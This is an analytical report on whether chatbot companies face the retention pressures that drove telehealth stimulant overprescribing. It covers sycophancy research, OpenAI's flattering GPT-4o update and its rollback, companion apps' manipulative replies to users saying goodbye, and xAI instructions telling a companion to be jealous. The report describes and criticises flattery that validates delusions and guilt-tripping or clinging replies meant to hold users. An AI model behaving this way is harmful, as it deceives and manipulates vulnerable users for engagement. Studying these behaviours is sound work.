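Counting from this starting date makes the pharmacies look faster than they were. Cerebral had been treating ADHD for more than a year by then, and Done for longer, so pharmacies had already seen many of these prescriptions. The chains seem to have acted more because of the publicity, or the fear of prosecution that came with it, than because of anything new in their own records. Truepill, which had the closest business relationship with Cerebral, took a little longer to act than Walmart and CVS.

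The pharmacies acted quickly partly because they could refuse prescriptions without having to prove anything, hold a hearing or find the patients another prescriber. When they refused every prescription from a company, they also turned away patients with a sound diagnosis and a careful clinician.

Pharmacists can be prosecuted for filling an improper prescription but risk little more than an angry customer if they refuse a legitimate one. Telehealth groups therefore asked the DEA to specify which warning signs should stop a pharmacist from filling an online prescription, or to protect pharmacists who followed a set procedure. The DEA declined to do either in the 2026 rule.

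## Do chatbot companies face the same commercial pressures?

Cerebral's investors wanted growth, which depended on keeping subscribers. Patients who got a controlled drug stayed slightly longer than those who didn't, but the drug did not suit everyone who got it. A chatbot company is in the same position only if something about its conversations brings people back and is bad for some of them. The most likely candidates are agreement, affection and length. The comparison with prescribing is an inference, but there is evidence on each part of it.

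### Growth and what a user is worth

Investors have put far more money into chatbots than they ever put into telepsychiatry. By April 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had closed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). That valuation was about 21 times its annualised revenue, which eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reported as roughly $40 billion that August. Investors pay that much only if they expect revenue to keep growing. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares while losing consumers to Google's Gemini.

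Most people who use chatbots pay nothing. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had 117 million users, but only about 1.9 million (1.6%) subscribed to its premium tiers, according to Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX*. xAI lost about $6.4 billion in 2025. Such a company can make money from free users by persuading them to subscribe or by showing them advertisements, and both require users to come back.

Companion apps sell subscriptions, paid extras and advertising, and they can charge for parts of the relationship. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI when Replika used its technology, recalled what happened when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts, he told a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

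A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from long conversations. Every reply uses computing power, so a subscriber who talks for hours each night costs more to serve than one who pays the same and asks one question a week. In any single month, the most profitable customer is one who pays and seldom writes. Done wanted similarly light use from its patients when it refused to pay clinicians for follow-up visits. This reasoning is based on pricing, not on any company's accounts. It suggests that the main pressure is to keep subscribers, and that long conversations matter mostly because people who talk a lot are probably slow to cancel.

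A chatbot company that sells advertising has a reason to prolong conversations, because longer conversations leave room for more advertisements. OpenAI has considered using ChatGPT's memory feature to personalise advertisements, according to The Decoder.

Selling to businesses weakens these pressures. Anthropic, which makes Claude, overtook OpenAI with annualised revenue above $65 billion, helped by a tool for programmers. A company that earns its money from businesses has less to gain from a lonely person's nightly conversations, although that person may be talking to the same model that businesses use.

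Therapy chatbots that employers or insurers buy for their members also face less of this pressure, because the user does not decide whether to renew. The buyer may want evidence that people get better or miss less work. If the company cannot supply that, it will probably offer usage figures instead, and will then want usage to rise. Whether outcomes or usage matters more presumably depends on the contract.

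### How a chatbot comes to please its users

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers written by people or by other models. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the qualities the company rewards.

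Training a chatbot on human ratings can make it flatter users if people rate flattering answers highly, even if no one asked for flattery. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. Many papers attribute it to human ratings, but two studies from late 2026 suggest that ratings are only part of the cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In the HH-RLHF dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public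 vote on anonymous answers, and 1.5 points in the third dataset. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

When Chatbot Arena users made moral or personal claims that the grader considered wrong, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer rose above the average to 23.4 points. This exception is important for emotional support, where a user might try to justify a cruel message to a former partner. In the third collection, annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, so the preference for flattery depends partly on whom a company asks and how.

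In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. They used three existing tests, one of which checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. They conclude that the responsibility may lie more with developers, who choose the earlier training examples, than with users' tastes.

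Neither study covers thumbs-up clicks and return visits from a company's own customers. Even if a chatbot acquires most of its sycophancy early in training, it could still become noticeably more sycophantic when a company trains it on those signals.

A company can also make a chatbot more agreeable by giving it a pleasant personality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an automated judge, whose scoring rules emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. These rules increased inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with rules that played down the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often. They also cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

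Memory has a larger measured effect. This feature saves details from past conversations and gives them to the model with the next question. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes it as a critical part of ChatGPT. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar by giving 14 models a fixed set of messages designed to invite agreement, with and without a user profile placed just before the message. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by almost seven percentage points. A long stretch of unrelated text slightly reduced it, so length alone does not explain the increase.

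People have good reasons to want a chatbot that remembers them, such as not having to explain a bereavement twice. Memory also makes it harder to switch to a competitor. A company could therefore add memory for good reasons and end up with a more sycophantic product that people are less likely to abandon.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at first because some colleagues could not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

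That month OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Engineers made many candidate versions. The changes included better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the best candidates to small groups of users and comparing the results. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

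Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it seemed wrong because it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so the team had only its impressions to weigh against HH's good figures. The company released HH on April 25.

OpenAI agrees with the newspaper on the main point. It has admitted that it launched the update because test users liked it, despite some expert testers' doubts, and that this was the wrong decision. It also lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests measure, though it does not mention users' daily returns as a reason for choosing HH.

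According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users soon complained. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up data probably made things worse.

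OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the previous version, which OpenAI restored, was one of those updates. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI's evidence on retention was better than Cerebral's in one way, because it came from an A/B test, while Cerebral had not run an experiment. A properly run A/B test assigns versions to similar groups, so it can show that a version caused people to return. But HH differed from its predecessor in several ways at once, so the test could not show how much of the increase came from flattery. The size of the increase isn't public either, so there is no figure to compare with Cerebral's 5–8%.

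Employees at the two companies also had different opportunities to resist. Each Cerebral clinician could keep refusing to prescribe after the campaign had begun, whereas one team at OpenAI objected before the release. Once OpenAI went ahead, nobody reviewed individual conversations as a clinician would have.

OpenAI corrected the mistake in days, while Cerebral's prescribing campaign lasted about a year. Public ridicule helped, because anyone could post the chatbot's absurd replies on social media. People are less likely to notice milder flattery, like that of the restored version, so it may do more for retention.

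### Usage figures after the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when its A/B tests look good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

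These commitments address the length of conversations more than retention. In the same statement, OpenAI said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that the product is useful. Often it does, but the measure also counts people who return daily because they cannot get through an evening without the chatbot. A break reminder costs a subscription business little, since shorter conversations use less computing power and the subscriber still pays.

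OpenAI took a commercial risk in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found GPT-5 cold and complained that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

In October Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the *Times*. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. Managers were thus seeking more daily users while they discussed the appeal of a less agreeable product, although growth targets are normal for a consumer business and OpenAI could have met this one with faster answers or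 better search.

Altman declared a "code red" in December over competition from Google. He wanted OpenAI to pause side projects such as its video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman's memo called for "better use of user signals" and argued that OpenAI should top the LM Arena ranking. LM Arena succeeded Chatbot Arena, whose voters had favoured agreeable answers to mistaken moral claims.

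OpenAI already had a method for using these signals. A passage from the December article, quoted on the personal website of ziyunli, calls it "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, so users were apparently not rewarding better science.

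OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, over the protests of users who found its replacement cold. The company said 0.1% of its users used the old model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, the number would be closer to 800,000. A company interested only in retention would have been slower to retire a product with such loyal users, although they were a small part of OpenAI's business.

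Current models still have trouble with dependence. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises much better than its predecessor but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

The most detailed experiments on retention tactics concern companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave. In three sets of real chats, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. When users say goodbye before closing the app, the company learns they are leaving while it can still try to keep them.

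The researchers tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion, said goodbye, and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for six kinds of emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something left to say, and pretending to physically restrain the user.

| App | Replies the researchers judged manipulative |
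|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Across the first five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The most common kind made users feel they were leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Some people would find that merely friendly. It is harder to excuse the replies in which the chatbot pretended to restrain the user, which were about 50 of the 1,000.

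Flourish, the exception, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it had no advertising or paid extras at the time. Its result fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but it is only one app. The pattern is weak among the others, since Chai showed advertisements but had a much lower rate than Replika, which showed none.

In a further experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and measured how long they stayed. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

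| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Some people stayed to find out what the chatbot would tell them, others wrote back in annoyance, and many were being polite. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed longer. In a sample of the conversations, three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

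The effects are proportionally large but small in absolute terms. Even the most effective reply kept people chatting less than a minute and a half longer than the neutral one. The participants were paid and were using a chatbot that was new to them. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure whether anyone came back the next day or renewed a subscription, which is what Cerebral tracked.

The last column suggests that cruder tactics could reduce retention. People who saw a needy or controlling reply were much more inclined to quit, so a company that tracked renewals would have a reason to remove such replies. The hint of "one more thing" kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. Market pressure would therefore tend to remove the replies that users resent but keep this hint, which they hardly notice.

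### What the companies intended

A manipulative reply does not prove that a company planned it. Language models imitate human writing, in which people often object when someone leaves. On Character.AI, users write many of the characters, and a user may have made one clingy on purpose. Nobody seems to have carefully optimised the replies either, since only about 58 of the 1,000 used the most effective tactic in the experiment, hinting at something left to say. But a company that promotes its most popular characters can profit from clinginess without asking for it, much as Cerebral kept patients who switched to a more lenient clinician.

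Evidence of intent is strongest at xAI. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, 2026) cites two people who said Musk repeatedly championed a measure called "user active seconds" in meetings during 2025. Weeks after he became a regular presence at its offices, the company released Ani, an anime-style companion. *The Washington Post* obtained Ani's instructions from the website's source code. They told Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive of the user. Another companion's instructions called for a connection that left people "wanting more right now".

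No published document links the measure to the instructions, and some adults may enjoy a jealous character as fiction. But xAI wrote instructions for its companion chatbots to use emotion to hold people's attention, so their behaviour was not an accident of training. Neither Musk nor the company responded to the newspaper's detailed questions.

Return rates influenced which version of its model OpenAI chose, and managers went ahead with it despite a warning. Nobody at the company seems to have wanted a sycophantic model, and its published rules discouraged such behavior. But staff had debated the risks of the companion chatbot Replika in 2020, and Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told the *Times* that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This doesn't show that OpenAI intended the harm, but it makes the lack of a sycophancy test five years later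 harder to excuse.

Outsiders have to infer most companion companies' motives from what their products do. Kentucky released its full complaint against Character.AI in October 2026, but the summary in BriefTea's *Kentucky Unredacts Character.AI Lawsuit* mentions harmful conversations and weak age checks but not retention targets. The most useful evidence would be a company's records of which versions it tested, how each affected return visits, and which one it released.

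## What is known about the benefits and harms of emotional support chatbots?

The best evidence that a chatbot can relieve mental illness comes from therapy chatbots, but most people who use chatbots for emotional support use other kinds. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed a therapy chatbot called Therabot using expert-written dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Therabot is generative, meaning it composes its own replies instead of following a script. The researchers published a clinical trial of it in March 2025, the first of any generative therapy chatbot according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

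*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a trial of the chatbot Therabot in 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half, chosen at random, got Therabot, and the rest went on a waiting list. The app prompted people to use it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. They spent about six hours on it on average. In all three groups, symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list, by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a psychological treatment.

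The Therabot trial compared users with people on a waiting list, which makes a benefit easier to find. People on the list knew they were getting nothing, while Therabot users had daily attention and a reason to expect improvement. The trial therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from what the chatbot wrote.

Therabot also had close human supervision. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior researcher, personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. That is about one intervention for every four users, so a service with a million similar users would need more than 260,000 over the same period. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health care without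 supervision.

### Later trials

The largest trial since then tested Kai, a chatbot that works inside a messaging app. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai's users finished 2.17 points better than the therapy group and 2.15 points better than the waiting-list group. Their depression also improved more than the waiting-list group's, but Kai had no effect on post-traumatic stress. The advantage in anxiety remained three months later, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

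Kai outperformed human-led therapy, as the university advertised, but the result is less impressive than it sounds because group therapy apparently did nothing for these students' anxiety. Kai's lead over group therapy was almost the same as its lead over no treatment. The students also rated their own symptoms, and about 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, according to HCPLive. The finding may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the trial.

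Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes how Kai also had a human support team on call day and night, which the software alerted when a user seemed to be at risk. The researchers reported no serious adverse events among Kai's 336 users. That is reassuring about common harms but not rare ones, because a trial of that size could record no such events even if they happened to nearly 1% of users.

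Several reviews from 2026 pool the results of smaller trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 trials of generative chatbots. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines ten trials of chatbots that deliver CBT. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers 11 trials with 2,220 participants. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals where available. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms.

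| Review | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Yesil | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| Yuan and colleagues | −0.40 | No significant effect |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | Outside the review's scope |

An effect of 0.21 is small. If you picked at random one person who had used the chatbot and one who hadn't, the user would be doing better about 56% of the time, against 50% if the chatbot did nothing. Even that may be an overestimate, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers used a more cautious method. They judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias.

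It is also unclear whether the chatbots' conversational ability helps users. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, found moderate benefits over little or no treatment but no reliable advantage over other conversational programs, although only two trials made the second comparison. A good set of exercises might still provide much of the benefit, whatever software delivers it.

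Few trials follow people for long. In one longer trial, researchers gave 200 pregnant women and new parents from ethnic minorities a generative chatbot about maternal health, and sent 200 others a children's book every month. After a year, the groups did not differ in anxiety or depression (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). It was not a therapy chatbot and the researchers did not select people for distress, so the result is better evidence about giving chatbots to a whole population than about treating patients.

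### Which products have been tested

These results mostly concern specialised chatbots that follow an established therapy. They don't cover companion chatbots and provide very little evidence about general assistants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 68% of British adults who had used AI for company or emotional support had used a general assistant, and 5% a purpose-built companion. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 74% of the 354 people who used AI for emotional support used ChatGPT.

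ChatGPT could be better or worse than Therabot for someone with depression. Its underlying model may be more capable, but nobody reads the messages as Jacobson did. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of chatbot directly by dividing 185 people among a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no treatment. A trial with about 60 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the real difference between two chatbots is probably smaller.

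People also use mental health software less in ordinary life than in trials, as *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out. When a company cites a trial to promote its app, the results usually come from people whom researchers reminded to open it.

### Loneliness and dependence

A conversation with a companion chatbot can make someone feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who chatted with one daily for a week rated their loneliness at 36.6 on average before a session and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. The effects over months are harder to establish, and the same person can feel relief and become dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more trouble controlling their use.

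In the best-known study of these effects, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time chatting ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely, dependent and sociable they were at the start.

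Although the study was randomised, that finding is weaker evidence because the researchers did not assign how much people used ChatGPT. Someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for four weeks made people lonelier overall. Participants averaged about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so we can learn little from the study about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

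Surprisingly, people who used the chatbot with an expressive voice became less dependent than those who used text, although the difference shrank with heavier use. But the researchers adjusted for time spent, and the voices had led people to talk longer. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort the comparison, so this result is less secure than an ordinary experimental one.

Kirk and colleagues at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute came closer to isolating the effect of a chatbot's personality. They altered an open model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. More than 2,000 people each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and a separate group of about 1,500 had a single conversation.

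At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. This suggests that a company that tests a relationship-seeking chatbot for a few days will overestimate how much users will like it a month later. The relationship-seeking versions also increased attachment. For example, people's sadness when conversations ended was about six points higher. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment.

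People become attached to friends and therapists and usually benefit, so attachment is not in itself a harm. The more worrying result is that four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health. But the participants were ordinary adults chatting for five to ten minutes, and many had no particular problem for a chatbot to solve.

A smaller trial found even less effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared talking to a companion with playing word games over 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or social health, and the word games were more habit-forming. The result gives some reason to doubt that these products are inherently addictive, though three weeks with an assigned companion may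 have little in common with a relationship someone has sought out.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily involved with the chatbots spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The estimated effect through reduced contact with people was small, as using the chatbots one standard deviation more intensively was associated with a drop in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations by this route.

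Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots may displace human company. But they measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so it is just as plausible that losing friends leads people to turn to Character.AI. More than 60% of the original users did not take part in the follow-up, and they may have included both the people who had recovered and those who were doing worst.

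### How chatbots answer people in crisis

Researchers can test a chatbot's replies without putting anyone at risk by writing the messages themselves. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements suggesting psychosis, such as suspicious or grandiose beliefs, and 79 neutral statements of similar length, and clinicians rated the replies. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that with the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher for the statements suggesting psychosis than for the neutral ones. With GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, the odds were about nine times higher.

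The ratios are this large partly because the neutral statements were easy to respond to, since almost any polite answer would do. The improvement between versions is encouraging, and OpenAI had already replaced the tested models by the time the results appeared in March 2026. But single messages are an easier test than real conversations, where a delusion can develop over weeks and the chatbot has many chances to agree with it.

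In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each one 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude generally handled the least and most dangerous questions as clinicians would want, but were inconsistent on those in between. Those intermediate questions matter because people in distress often ask indirectly. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all can also fail them by ending a conversation with someone who has told nobody else.

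Eating disorders pose a different problem because advice that is harmless to most people can be dangerous to someone with anorexia. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it gave them weight-loss tips. Trials offer little guidance on this risk. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that participants in the Therabot trial were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one, and describes a pilot of another chatbot with only 26 patients.

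Tests like these show what a chatbot can write, but not how often real users receive such replies or what they do afterwards. A team including the psychiatrist John Torous reviewed 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and catalogued 22 types of harm. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the reviewers concluded that it was still unclear how often sycophancy occurs or how it affects users.

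### Signs of crisis, psychosis and deaths

OpenAI has access to ChatGPT conversations that outside researchers can't see. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

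These figures depend on OpenAI's own definitions and detection methods. They also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because people who were already suicidal or psychotic use it too. OpenAI could learn more about ChatGPT's effect by running A/B tests that compare how often users of different versions show signs of crisis, as it has already done to compare how often users return.

A *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Two teenagers' deaths have drawn the most attention. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot, and Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in 2025 after discussing suicide at length with ChatGPT. Both families sued.

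A saved conversation can show what a chatbot told someone and when, which is more than doctors usually know about the weeks before a suicide, but it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. When someone develops psychosis, the evidence that a chatbot helped cause it is stronger if the person had no earlier illness, if the chatbot introduced part of the delusion, and if the person improved after they stopped using it. Even then, they might have begun talking to the chatbot all night because they were already becoming manic.

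Individual cases also can't show how common such harm is. The worldwide suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year, so around 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on them. If it raised or lowered that risk by 5%, the number of deaths would change by about 3,600 a year, which no collection of news reports could reveal. Accounts from users who say a chatbot saved their life have the same limitation. Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots have eased some people's suicidal thoughts, and those accounts deserve as much attention as reports of harm.

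### When a chatbot changes or disappears

In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play from its companion chatbots. Many users said a partner they had known for months had become cold or turned into someone else, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. Luka restored the feature the next month for people who had joined before the change.

Users can grieve when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot. Replika users reported intense loss when the company abruptly altered or ended the relationship, according to research by Laestadius and colleagues summarised in *Irresponsible Counselors*. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found similar grief over new model versions in an online community for people with AI partners, according to *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to such attachments. The protests when OpenAI retired GPT-4o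 fit this pattern.

Forum posts come from people who felt strongly enough to write, so they show that the grief is real but not how common it is. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, which offers a rough check, participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. They had used the chatbot for only a month and had not chosen it, so any effect is notable, but this was sadness on a rating scale, far from a psychiatric emergency.

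Therapy chatbots also close. Woebot, one of the oldest, shut its consumer app in June 2025 after giving users notice. Unlike Done's patients, a person who loses one chatbot can find another within minutes. But the new chatbot will not have the old one's personality or shared history, which were some users' main reason for using it. A company could reduce the shock by announcing changes early and letting users export their conversations. It could also keep the old version running temporarily, although that is harder to justify if it is withdrawing that version for safety reasons.

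### Missing records

Much about the effects of stimulants is still unknown, but researchers have records of stimulant use that they lack for chatbots. State databases record the stimulant prescriptions that pharmacies fill, including the dose, and researchers have linked high doses of Adderall to psychosis. Researchers have no agreed way to measure a dose of chatbot use, and a doctor treating someone for psychosis may not know that the patient had been talking to a chatbot.

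The company usually holds the only record of a harmful conversation, apart from any copy in the user's account. Even the company may not have all of it, because in the survey of 354 people who used AI for emotional support, 29% used more than one service. A clinician can look up a patient's other stimulant prescriptions, but a chatbot company has no way to know what a user told a competitor's product.

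Chatbot companies' records are much better in one respect, which is that they might describe a user's condition in the user's own words. A prescription database would show that a Done patient received Adderall every month, but not that the patient had become delusional or that relatives had begged the company to stop prescribing it. A chatbot's logs might contain all of that. If companies allowed it, researchers could learn a great deal by linking consenting users' logs to their medical records. In the meantime, Shen and colleagues advise clinicians to ask patients routinely about chatbot use, which would put some of this information into medical records.

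## What happens when an AI system renews psychiatric prescriptions?

None of the chatbots described so far can prescribe a drug, but Utah allows three companies to run AI systems that renew prescriptions a clinician has already written. Doctronic, which offers a general health chatbot and video visits with doctors, began in January 2026 with a long list of common medicines. Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, signed an agreement in March that covers only psychiatric drugs. Utah has since added August AI.

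Legion's system has produced no results yet. Constantin (2026) reported on December 2, in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, that the company planned to start by the end of the year. The company had treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas and raised more than $23 million in total. The only evidence from practice so far comes from Doctronic, whose drug list includes many of the same antidepressants.

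### An exception for one company at a time

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for a single company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Each exemption initially lasts at most 12 months, and the office can end it at any time, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state wants to learn from these trials whether to change the rule for everyone.

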